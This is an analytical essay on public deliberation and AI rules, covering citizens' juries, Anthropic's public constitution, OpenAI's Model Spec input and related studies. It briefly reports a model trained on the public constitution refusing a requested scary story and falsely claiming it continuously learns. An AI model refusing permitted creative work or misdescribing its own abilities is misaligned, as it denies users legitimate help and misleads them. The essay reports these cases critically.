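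None of the six additions reached the jury's top five that morning. The jurors still cared most about points they had raised before the talk, such as control over their own data. But by the end of the day, the need for human "fail-safes" was fifth on the final list. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the choice to discuss this risk shaped the result. Discussing it at the end of the talk may also have mattered. A second jury that heard the same ten points in a different order could have shown how much.

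Evidence can be presented by witnesses on opposing sides as well as in a balanced talk by one person. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) describes three juries on wind farms in Scotland, with 47 members in all. Each jury heard one neutral witness, two in favour of wind farms and two against. Witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and took questions for about 20, then answered any remaining questions in writing before the jury met again two or three weeks later.

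No witnesses attended the second meeting, so none could dominate the deliberations. Two of the organisers sat in as "information officers", who could refer jurors back to the evidence or step in when a misunderstanding was affecting the discussion. This precaution is sensible, but it lets the organisers decide what counts as a misunderstanding. That is easy enough if a juror misremembers the height of a turbine, but much harder if a juror on an AI panel says that a chatbot "lies", which some experts would call a mistake and others a fair description.

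Roberts and colleagues rank letting the members identify witnesses as the best way to choose them, and recommendation by the body that commissioned the jury as the worst. But members new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, and may pick people who already agree with them. Letting members choose from a list of willing candidates is a compromise, though someone still has to decide who is on the list. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022), a research brief, found no detailed and transparent account of how experts had been selected.

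The choice of witnesses matters because members learn much of what they know about the issue from them. Roberts and colleagues cite research in which the information members received influenced their opinions more than any other part of the process. In the New Haven poll, discussion itself changed views. The two findings could both hold if members use discussion to work out what they think of the evidence.

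### Politicians and citizens at the same tables

The Irish Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 came close to putting lay people and professionals through the same process. Its members were a chairman, 33 politicians and 66 citizens selected at random by a research company. They met over several weekends to consider changes to the constitution, including same-sex marriage, the voting age and the electoral system. Citizens and politicians sat together at tables of about eight with a trained facilitator, and voted by secret ballot so that parties could not tell their politicians what to do.

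*The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the politicians had dominated. Note-takers at the tables counted 560 contributions from citizens and 356 from politicians. The resulting split of 61 to 39 per cent is each group's share of the total, although the paper presents it as a comparison per head. Dividing by the number of seats gives about 8.5 contributions per citizen and 10.8 per politician, so politicians spoke roughly 27 per cent more often. This comparison is approximate because a brief "I agree" counted the same as a long speech, and attendance varied.

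| Measure | Citizens | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions per seat | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Survey answers agreeing that some people dominated | 14% | 9% |
| Favoured changing the electoral system before the debate | 71% of 24 | 43% of 7 |
| Favoured same-sex marriage before the debate | 76% of 45 | 100% of 6 |
| Favoured changing the voting age before the debate | 50% of 38 | 71% of 17 |

Few citizens felt that anyone had dominated, and most of the nine citizens interviewed spoke well of the politicians. One said the politicians had their say and then "they'd shut up". Complaints were a little more common in the weeks on the electoral system and parliamentary reform, which politicians know and care most about. In a British experiment in 2015, citizens who deliberated alongside politicians were more likely to feel dominated than those who met without them. That experiment lasted only two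 weekends, while the Irish members had more than a year to get used to one another.

Members also gave their opinions before and after each weekend's debate, and these showed a small net shift towards change, about 6 answers out of 334. About 22 of the 73 answers that initially opposed a change switched to support (30 per cent), while about 16 of the 261 that initially supported one switched to opposition (6 per cent). The percentages differ much more than the counts because far more answers were supportive to begin with.

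These figures combine citizens and politicians. Farrell and colleagues looked for differences between the two groups in the weekend surveys, but they report only that the results were not significant. Between 6 and 17 politicians answered on each topic, so the surveys could have detected only a very large difference. There was also no control group. The published results therefore do not show which group changed its views more, although both went through the same process.

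If the politicians swayed the citizens on any topic, it was most likely the electoral system. Politicians were more sceptical of reform than citizens at the start, and support then fell. Farrell and colleagues say opinion moved from favouring reform to opposing it, but among the 31 people whose answers they could compare, the number of supporters fell only from 20 to 17, still a majority. Even if the politicians caused the fall, the citizens may have been learning from the politicians' practical knowledge of elections, or giving way to people who were protecting their seats.

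Politicians are an imperfect stand-in for experts. On the electoral system they had both knowledge and a personal stake, so the results cannot show which one mattered. On blasphemy or same-sex marriage, most of them had no more professional knowledge than the citizens. They were also practised public speakers, and many had volunteered or been chosen by their party. An engineer whose employer sells chatbots would similarly have both knowledge and a stake on an AI panel, but a university researcher with no such employer might not. Farrell and colleagues recommend choosing politicians by lottery too, and not using mixed forums for topics in which politicians have a vested interest.

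### Should an AI system have to explain itself?

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and a health research centre commissioned the juries to inform guidance the ICO was writing with The Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for AI. Their report, *Project explAIn* (2019), names the witnesses. Sonia Olhede explained the trade-off and Rhiannon Webster explained the law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield for putting explanations first. Allan Tucker described what explanations the systems might give.

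*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the votes of juries of 18 people, who met for five days. For each of four uses of AI, the jurors chose between three imaginary systems.

| Use of the system | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
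| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Most jurors rejected Winfield's advice on strokes and kidneys, and most rejected Freitas's advice on job applicants and offenders, so the jurors did not simply adopt one expert's position. They also had reasons for treating the cases differently. A patient needs the right kidney quickly and can do little with an explanation of the match, whereas a rejected applicant can use an explanation to improve, or to challenge a biased decision.

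However, other witnesses may have contributed to this pattern. For the medical cases, jurors watched interviews with a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the non-medical cases, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the votes. Jurors might have wanted explanations even more if they had met someone a computer had wrongly rejected for a job.

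The two juries also disagreed about recruitment, although they had the same facilitators, materials and presentations. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle system. In Manchester, each system got six votes. The jurors may have differed from the start, or an early speaker in one city may have influenced the rest. If the ICO had paid for only the Coventry jury, the result would have looked like a clear public preference for compromise.

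Nobody asked the jurors to choose between the systems before they heard the witnesses, so the votes cannot show whether their views changed. In a screening question, the closest evidence of their earlier views, 23 of the 36 jurors were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems become more accurate. Most later accepted unexplained decisions in medicine, but those votes were about explanations in particular settings, so they are not directly comparable with answers about removing people from decisions in general.

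### What professionals made of the jurors' answers

In a separate survey of 170 physicians, which van der Veer and colleagues compared with the jury results, 88 per cent preferred AI systems that explain themselves. Only 5 of the 36 jurors preferred a system with any explanation for diagnosing strokes. The difference is hard to interpret because only the jurors were told that an explanation would reduce accuracy. Many jurors would presumably also have chosen an explanation if it had not made the system less accurate. Physicians also have to answer for their decisions and explain them to patients, so they may want explanations for their own use.

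A month after the juries, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute showed the findings to three roundtables of people who build, buy or oversee AI systems. One was made up of data scientists, another of senior executives, and the third of data protection officers, lawyers and consultants. Participants generally thought that what the jurors wanted was modest and achievable. Some agreed with the jurors that AI systems should give explanations much like those people give. Others wanted a higher standard, because people often give explanations that make themselves look good.

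Some participants also challenged the question, arguing that the jurors had faced a false choice because engineers can find ways to explain even very accurate systems. Others doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving the wrong diagnosis. In 100 cases, the most accurate system makes 5 mistakes and the fully explained one makes 25. Jurors will probably vote for accuracy if they picture the 20 people spared a mistake, but they might hesitate if they picture the 5 who still get a wrong diagnosis and have no explanation to help them find the error.

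The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute accept both criticisms as limitations. They presented a stark choice for simplicity, and they concede that this may have led jurors to trust accuracy too much. The criticisms would have been excellent challenges to put to the jurors, but they came after the juries had finished. Nor did anyone record the professionals' votes on the four cases before and after they saw the jurors' reasons. Challenging the jurors with these criticisms and recording the professionals' votes would have brought the project much closer to directly comparing how the two groups respond to challenge.

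### Newer panels and the Citizens' Track

Later panels were mostly meant to influence policy rather than to measure changes in members' views. In 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI alongside the British government's AI safety summit. Its 11 members went to public talks around the summit, questioned experts and wrote recommendations. In 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people over three weekends to write down what they wanted from European AI policy. As with the Swiss assembly, the joint texts do not show how much individual members changed their views.

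The 2026 assembly in Snohomish County also produced joint recommendations, but its members' questions did surprise a specialist. It is harder for members to do this when organisers settle every topic in advance.

The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be central to international AI governance. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process. It then scheduled workshops for September, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies on AI.

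A shared toolkit would make assemblies cheaper and easier to compare. But if it came with a standard set of talks, every community would hear the same risks in the same order, as Kennedy's jurors did. Hundreds of assemblies might then reach similar conclusions because of the talks, and observers could easily mistake this for worldwide agreement.

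## Publicly sourced constitutions and model rules

Unlike citizens' assemblies or Meta's polls on chatbot behaviour, most exercises in which the public helps write rules for chatbots collect votes, rankings and comments from people working alone. These exercises can't measure how much challenging questions change lay views. Specialists still influence the rules, though, by choosing the questions, editing the answers and reviewing the results.

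### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew a constitution from public votes. Huang and colleagues supplied 21 example statements and had each participant cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation.

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and insults. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no means of reporting anything. Engineers are well placed to judge that, but the person who proposed the rule had no chance to reply that a chatbot could at least tell users where to report a crime.

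To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. A program sorted voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement's score was

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

A statement supported by everyone in one group but only 60 per cent of the other scores 0.60, while one with 85 per cent support in both scores about 0.72, so statements that appeal to both groups score higher. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's own constitution. They matched that number because they expected a document of similar length to be safer to train on.

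That cut-off was close to the median score of 0.70, so chance probably affected whether some statements were included. Each statement received about 139 votes on average. If half the votes came from each group, the 95 per cent interval for the score of a statement with 85 per cent support in both groups would run from roughly 0.62 to 0.82.

The measure also excluded contested statements. One put the common good above individual preferences, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither won enough support across the groups. Hearing the other side might have been especially useful on these questions, but the exercise left them out of the constitution.

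Three researchers then merged similar statements, so that an idea would not count for more just because many people had submitted it. The team then reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between two replies, the form Anthropic's training method uses. The table shows one statement at each stage, alongside the closest principle from the company's own constitution.

| Stage | Wording |
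|---|---|
| Submitted | "Never sexually harass" |
| Edited for voting | "The AI should never sexually harass users." |
| Public constitution | Choose the reply "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" |
| Anthropic's constitution | Choose the reply that is "least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful" |

The participant's three words rule out sexual harassment without specifying a victim. The edited version mentions only users, so it no longer clearly covers a chatbot that helps someone write harassing messages to a colleague. The version in the public constitution turns the ban into a comparison based on how users would see the reply, rather than on whether it is harassment. The training method requires some kind of comparison, and the researchers tried to change as little as possible, but participants voted on the edited version and never saw the one used to train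 the model.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge making many decisions, including how to screen participants, write examples, set the cut-off and word the instructions. For some steps, two or three people worked independently and then resolved their differences. This protects against one researcher's quirks, but not against assumptions they all shared.

### Half the same as the company's rules

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints the 75 public principles alongside the company's 58 and reports an overlap of roughly 50 per cent in concepts and values. The researchers reached this figure by labelling each principle with a word or two, such as "objectivity", looking for matches and agreeing on the doubtful cases. They counted the principle on sexual harassment as a borderline match because the company's version includes harassment in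 a list of hostile behaviour. The overlap would probably be smaller if matching principles had to rule out the same replies.

The public constitution emphasizes impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more than the company's does. The company's constitution includes a rule that the chatbot should not give the impression of medical expertise, and no public principle closely matches it.

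Some of the overlap is circular, because seven of the 21 example statements drew on Anthropic's constitution and at least five of these reappear among the public principles, either alone or merged with others. Both documents contain, in identical words, an instruction to choose the reply that is "least threatening or aggressive". A principle about human rights and equality, which Anthropic uses as its first illustration of the similarity between the documents, also began as one of the researchers' example statements.

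This doesn't explain most of the overlap. If half of the 75 principles match, or about 37, then about 46 per cent of the other 70 would still match after leaving out the five. Voters could also reject the examples. The researchers had offered a principle telling the chatbot to obey the user, but the final list doesn't include one. The circularity matters more for individual principles, because a reader could take public support for a principle as independent confirmation of the company's judgement when the company had in effect suggested it.

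### Consequences the voters never considered

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical model on the company's. During training, an AI system compares possible replies against the principles, and the model learns to produce replies like those the system selects. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

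The model trained on the public constitution gave some replies that would probably have surprised the voters. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the model trained on the company's constitution wrote one. The public constitution includes a principle to prefer the reply that is "least scary". People who supported the statement behind this principle may have been thinking of chatbots that frighten users, not of horror stories. A facilitator could have asked whether they wanted the rule to apply when someone requests a ghost story. The constitution also includes a principle to prefer the most creative reply, but voters were not asked which principle should take priority when two conflict.

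The researchers also asked both models whether they could learn new things. The model trained on the public constitution answered "Absolutely!" and said it was continuously learning and improving. The other replied that experience did not change its knowledge. The public constitution favours replies that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", and an engineer could have warned voters that such a model does not learn from its conversations. The researchers had removed the rule about reporting crimes because the model could not follow it, but kept this one, so they seem to have applied that test unevenly.

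Huang and colleagues suggest that future exercises show participants examples of model behaviour and let them deliberate. Either step would give people a chance to reconsider a rule before it was applied to a model.

### OpenAI's rankings and internal review

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In August 2025, OpenAI published an exercise in which people living in 19 countries ranked replies to prompts without reading the document. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking.

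OpenAI chose the prompts and generated replies to represent different opinions about the best answer. The variety matters because people can only express a preference if the replies they see differ on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduces a set of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, argues that the replies researchers usually offer are too similar to reveal the main ways values differ around the world.

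OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. If this means agreement on which of two replies is better, random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. It also depends on how the model interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI had trained the model on human preference data, so where the document was vague, the model may have ranked replies by what people usually like. That would overstate the public's agreement with the document.

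Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The company tried two ways of turning the disagreements into draft changes. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as the importance participants would attach to indirect hints of suicidal intent.

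Internal reviewers then decided which changes to adopt, taking into account safety policy, planned products and risks that could not be seen in the rankings. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to chatbots, lists the main outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more tailored political content, despite considerable support among participants, because people could use it to target individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put off that change until it had done more research and product development.

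The argument about political targeting is serious, and participants could have considered it too. Someone who likes a leaflet written for one undecided voter may not have imagined a campaign sending a million different versions. OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not weigh such trade-offs, and gives the example of people judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals.

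The gap between the participants and the reviewers has at least two possible explanations. The participants may only have lacked information, and would have agreed with the refusal once they heard the objection. Or they might still have wanted the change after hearing it, perhaps because they cared more about free expression or thought the company was exaggerating the danger. OpenAI could have tested which was true by putting the reviewers' objections to the participants and asking them again.

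The changes to the Model Spec don't show whether the reviewers changed their minds either. OpenAI distinguishes changes of principle from clarifications, which fix ambiguous wording when its principles already fit what participants wanted. A reviewer can approve a clarification without changing their opinion. OpenAI has not published what the reviewers thought before and after reading the public's reasons.

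Showing people draft rules seems practical. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

### Asking people for their reasons

A ranking shows which reply someone prefers but not why. In the same study, participants ranked the replies to a prompt, then rated six prepared criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10. They could also write and rate their own criteria. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the results in *CoVal*, covering 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

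Participants did not see the criteria that others had written, so only the author rated each of those. This affects how much they count. When the researchers use the full set of criteria to score a reply, the weight of each criterion is

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

If 16 people give a prepared criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A participant's own criterion with a rating of 5 has a weight of only 5, and the participant would have to rate it 10, the maximum, to match the prepared one. Giving the opinion of 16 people more weight than the opinion of one is reasonable, but the other participants might also have supported the new criterion if they had seen it. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the prepared criteria may have anchored people's answers.

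The researchers also used a language model and human review to produce a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes a request for relevant Islamic context and another for no religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The shorter version omits both. It is easier for developers to use, but it no longer shows that participants disagreed. Nobody had asked the two sides to respond to each other.

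In a follow-up study, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked new replies. People preferred the reply with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time, so the criteria reflect some of what people want. The researchers could also have tested how firmly the returning participants held their criteria, by showing a random half of them the strongest opposing criterion and then asking all of them to rate their own again.

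In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) use people's reasons to write whole constitutions. One person in their data chose between two polite replies to a message full of made-up words, and rejected one because its request to rephrase the message in English sounded dismissive. A program given only the choice might conclude that the person liked longer replies.

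Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses language models to turn such reasons into principles, group similar ones and summarise them. It adds principles from general statements about how AI should behave. These statements come from PRISM, a data set that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Bell and colleagues asked 51 people to compare a constitution made this way with one that a program had inferred from choices alone. For their own use, 41 preferred the new constitution and 10 preferred the other. Only the new constitution drew on the general statements, so this result does not show that the written reasons made the difference. Many people who preferred the new constitution mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, which came up more often in the general statements than in the written reasons.

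Another 50 people rated principles from the two constitutions one at a time, and their ratings mostly did not differ significantly between the two. People may have noticed what a constitution lacked only when they could see all of it. The Anthropic exercise may have the same limitation, because participants voted on an average of 34 separate statements and never saw the finished constitution. They could have agreed with every principle and still thought the whole document neglected something important.

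Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify. No experts revised the principles, and the people whose words were used to write them never saw the result.

### What changed when experts revised the draft

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) consulted the public and experts in turn to develop policies on how chatbots should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each policy took about two weeks, involved more than 1,500 Americans and cost around $10,000.

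First, a few hundred people read about the issue online, wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. GPT-4 drafted clauses from the answers that had support across demographic groups, and the organisers selected 7 to 15 of these clauses. Experts commented on this draft, and the organisers revised it. Another group from the public then gave feedback and wrote arguments for and against the policy, which led to further revisions. Finally, about 1,000 people read the policy and a selection of those arguments, then voted.

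The policy on medical advice shows most clearly what the experts contributed. The first draft told the chatbot to use "trusted sources" without saying which ones. After doctors commented, the organisers added a ranking that put the guidelines of medical societies first, followed by analyses that combine many studies, single randomised trials, observational studies and, last, doctors' opinions. Few lay participants could have written this ranking. It answers a mostly factual question about how reliable different kinds of evidence are, and it makes the public's request easier to follow.

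Of those who voted, 75 per cent supported the final policy on medical advice, 78 per cent the one on vaccines and 81 per cent the one on wars and conflicts. These figures can't show whether the experts' revisions made the policies more popular, because there was no comparable vote on the earlier drafts. The organisers also chose the experts through their personal networks and decided how to use their comments. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant facilitators could harm the legitimacy of the process.

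The researchers measured one change in lay views. Voters said whether they supported a policy, judged each of its clauses and then answered the first question again. Support rose for all three policies. Voters may have liked the details once they had read them closely, or those who had just approved most of the clauses may have felt they could hardly reject the whole policy. The study had no control group to help separate these explanations, and the researchers did not measure the effect of the arguments for and against, which were the closest thing to a challenge. They also did not report how the experts' views changed.

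Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, tried to divide the work by asking the public what a chatbot should achieve and experts which rules would achieve it. They did this because someone judging replies to a person in a health crisis may want the one that gives that person the best chance of survival, but be wrong about which one it is. About 300 Americans suggested objectives for conversations about mental health, seven mental health experts refined them in a two-hour workshop, and another 300 or so members of the public voted.

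The refined objectives had between 96 and 98 per cent support, compared with 76 per cent for an earlier mental health policy developed by a similar process. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. They are probably right, but that makes the higher figure less useful to someone writing rules. For example, almost everyone wants a chatbot to keep a suicidal user safe, but people may disagree strongly about whether it should alert the user's family.

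The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. The public did not vote on these rules. A rule's score for an objective was the share of experts who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt. The average score was 0.35, which could mean that 35 per cent expected a rule to help and nobody expected it to hurt, or that 55 per cent expected it to help and 20 per cent expected it to hurt. A modest average does not mean the rules are poor, because a rule may serve one objective very well and have nothing to do with the others. But the experts may also have disagreed about some rules, and lay people might have wanted to hear about that.

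The division of labour was also less strict than it sounds, because the experts had already refined the objectives. Replacing a vague word with a precise one during that workshop could have changed what the public was asking for. The researchers did not put the original objectives to a vote, so the refinement's effect on support is unknown.

### The rule-writers' own views

The table compares the exercises on whether the public could approve the result and whether anyone measured how views changed.

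| Exercise | Who turned public input into rules | Public vote on the result | Change in views measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | Researchers | Only on separate statements | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 rankings | Staff and a reasoning model, then internal reviewers | No | No |
| CoVal | A language model with human review | No, but people ranked replies | No |
| Grounded Constitutional AI | Language models | Other people compared two constitutions | No |
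| Policies on medicine, vaccines and war | GPT-4, organisers and experts | Yes | Public only, without controls |
| Mental health objectives and rules | GPT-4 and experts | On the objectives only | No |

None of these exercises put the same challenge to the public and to the people who write the rules, and no AI company seems to have published one that does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

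Even if a company put the same objection to the public and its own staff, it would have to interpret the staff's answers carefully. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of the Model Spec's hierarchy of instructions. A reviewer who rejects a good argument may therefore be following company policy despite privately finding it persuasive. Asking reviewers for their own opinions separately from their decisions would help distinguish the two, as long as they could answer anonymously. Participants also can't judge whether this kind of review weakens the public's mandate unless they learn what the reviewers changed and why.

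## What this means for the legitimacy of public rules for AI

Suppose a company lets its chatbot act human as long as the user knows it is a machine, but a retired teacher thinks machines should never imitate people. The company can tell the teacher that it asked a thousand members of the public. Whether that is a good answer depends partly on how those people reached their view.

Legitimacy here means a rule's standing to bind people who disagree with it, which is separate from acceptance, or whether people go along with it. People may go along with a rule because they have never heard of it or because changing chatbots is a nuisance, but neither reason makes the rule legitimate. They may also resent a tax that an elected parliament passed properly. Surveys can measure acceptance, but legitimacy also depends on an argument about what entitles someone to make the rule.

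OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. If a human-like manner is only a default, the teacher can tell the chatbot to drop it, and so can object only on other people's behalf. A hard rule against human-like chatbots would need a stronger justification, because an old man who lives alone and enjoys the conversation could not opt out.

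### Which majority should count

One person's opinion makes almost no difference to policy, so few people have much reason to study a question about AI before a pollster asks it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five American polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, which may explain some of the 22-point range. A politician who wanted to follow public opinion could choose whichever figure was most convenient.

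Fishkin argues that a deliberative poll gives governments something better to follow. A good random sample starts with roughly the same views as the public, so its final views show what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to consider the issue. In one of his examples, a 2011 poll in Japan, support for replacing the state pension with individual investment funds fell from 69 to 29 per cent. He attributes the fall to people realising that they would carry the investment risk themselves. He compares relying on people's views before they deliberate to convicting a defendant on a vote the jury took before the trial.

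The comparison with a jury is only partly persuasive. In a trial, the defendant's lawyer can call witnesses and object to evidence, but the organisers of a poll choose most of what participants hear.

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that Fishkin's case for deliberative polls undermines itself. The polls appeal to people because the sample mirrors the public and because deliberation filters out uninformed opinions. Yet the more deliberation changes participants' opinions, the less the sample resembles the public. She cites John Parkinson's observation that participants who have studied an issue are more like experts on it than like ordinary citizens. She calls it usurpation if they then claim to speak for the people.

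Organisers could instead argue that a forum makes better decisions. Lafont replies that they would then have to explain why a random group with a few days' training should decide when experts are available. They would also have to explain why they don't add knowledgeable foreigners, or exclude biased people the way courts do when selecting juries.

Her objection is stronger the more lay views shift. Meta's 2023 forum had no clear effect on the average answer to most proposals, so the objection would be weak there. It matters most for a rule that would have lost without the deliberation.

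Fishkin has two main replies. The first is that governments have to decide somehow, and an ordinary poll also leaves out nearly everyone, so the choice is between two samples, only one of which has thought about the question. The second is that people outside the forum need not follow it blindly if they can read the reasons that changed participants' minds.

Fishkin would also like to remove the gap. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to discuss the issues in local groups and question experts. He now suggests that automated moderators could make this affordable online. If nearly everyone took part, hardly anyone would have to follow other people's deliberations. That might work before a general election, but companies revise chatbot rules too often to hold a national holiday for each revision.

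Other political theorists reply to Lafont that legitimacy comes in degrees and has several sources. On this view, an assembly can add to a rule's legitimacy even though most people never took part.

### A rule that gains its majority late

In an invented example, 100 randomly chosen people deliberate on whether a chatbot may act human if the user knows it is a chatbot. A control group's views do not change.

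| | Support it afterwards | Oppose it afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported it before | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Opposed it before | 22 | 36 | 58 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The company adopts the rule, and the retired teacher, who wasn't invited, objects. The company probably can't reply that the teacher would have agreed after a weekend of discussion. Of the 58 people who began as opponents, 22 (38 per cent) changed their minds, so if the teacher resembles them, the teacher would probably still have been against it. Lafont's point about individuals is that the participants who remained opposed heard the same information and thought about it just as long, so outsiders cannot assume that the winning side speaks for them.

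Fishkin could accept all this, because majority rule doesn't require that the losing side would have come to agree. If the company followed the original majority, it would ban human-like chatbots and override the 42 people who wanted them, partly because of 22 objections that people gave up within a weekend.

Fishkin has the stronger case on which majority should guide a rule-writer, but Lafont has the stronger case on what the company may say about it. The company could truthfully say that "most of a random sample supported this after hearing both sides", but not that "the public chose this", because the public would still vote it down by 58 to 42.

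Lafont would keep such forums and let a minority use the results to contest the prevailing opinion, by showing that a representative sample came to agree with the minority once informed. Supporters of human-like chatbots could publicise the argument about lonely users and ask everyone else to consider it. But Lafont is wary of using a forum to bypass the public. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed doing so for criminal sentencing, because he feared that politicians would exploit anger over a horrific crime. She thinks a country protects itself from such manipulation only when its citizens have settled the question for themselves. A company that quietly adopted the chatbot rule would be vulnerable in the same way the first time a newspaper reported that a lonely user had come to harm.

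All of this assumes that the 22 people changed their minds for reasons they would stand by.

### Four possible results

If researchers challenge lay people and experts in the same way, lay people might change their views more, or both groups might change theirs about equally. In either case, the change might be learning or distortion.

| | Learning | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people shift more | Use the public's views from after the forum, and experts for facts | Repair the forum before relying on it, and use experts where they have shown skill |
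| Both shift about equally | Challenge both groups before using the views of either | Repair the process for both, with no reason to prefer experts |

If lay people shift more because they have more to learn, their later answers are a much better guide than their first ones. On a factual question, they may end up with the view the experts started with, which the company could have learned faster by asking the experts. On a moral question, the experts' starting view has no special authority, so the company still needs the considered public view. Such a large shift also leaves participants furthest from the views of people who did not take part, so the company has the most to explain.

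If lay people shift more than experts because the forum distorts their views, repairing the forum is a better remedy than handing the decision to experts. A bad forum can make people look more suggestible than they are, as happened to the less confident participants who heard only one adviser in the COVID-19 experiment, and an expert who doesn't move may have been wrong from the start. Leaving the decision to experts might be reasonable when the task is to apply a written rule to a chatbot's replies, if experts are as steady there as Kahan's judges were on points of law.

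When experts and the public learn about equally, both had gaps in what they knew or had considered. Engineers may not have thought about lonely users, and bus drivers may not have known what AI training can achieve. A company that briefed the public for a weekend but relied on its engineers' first impressions would be combining considered opinions with unconsidered ones. It should question both groups, perhaps together, as some of the Delphi panels on maternal health did.

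If a one-sided session distorts lay and expert views equally, the distortion gives a company no reason to prefer experts. Suppose that with full information and time to reflect, lay people would rate a rule 5 out of 10 and experts would rate it 4. If the session raises both ratings by a point, the company sees 6 and 5.

lay error = 6 − 5 = 1

expert error = 5 − 4 = 1

Switching to the experts leaves an error of the same size. Combining the groups doesn't help either, because their average is now 5.5 when it should be 4.5. The company may have other reasons to ask experts, such as their knowledge of whether the rule is workable, but those reasons don't depend on the shift. Replacing the public with a panel of philosophers would not have removed the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found.

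Averaging expert and lay views helps only when the two groups err in opposite directions, for example if engineers favour their employer's product and lay people side with the critic who spoke last. Even then, the errors would cancel exactly only by luck. Experts could also shift more than lay people, and the company would then have to ask the same questions about the experts.

### Who has to defend a view

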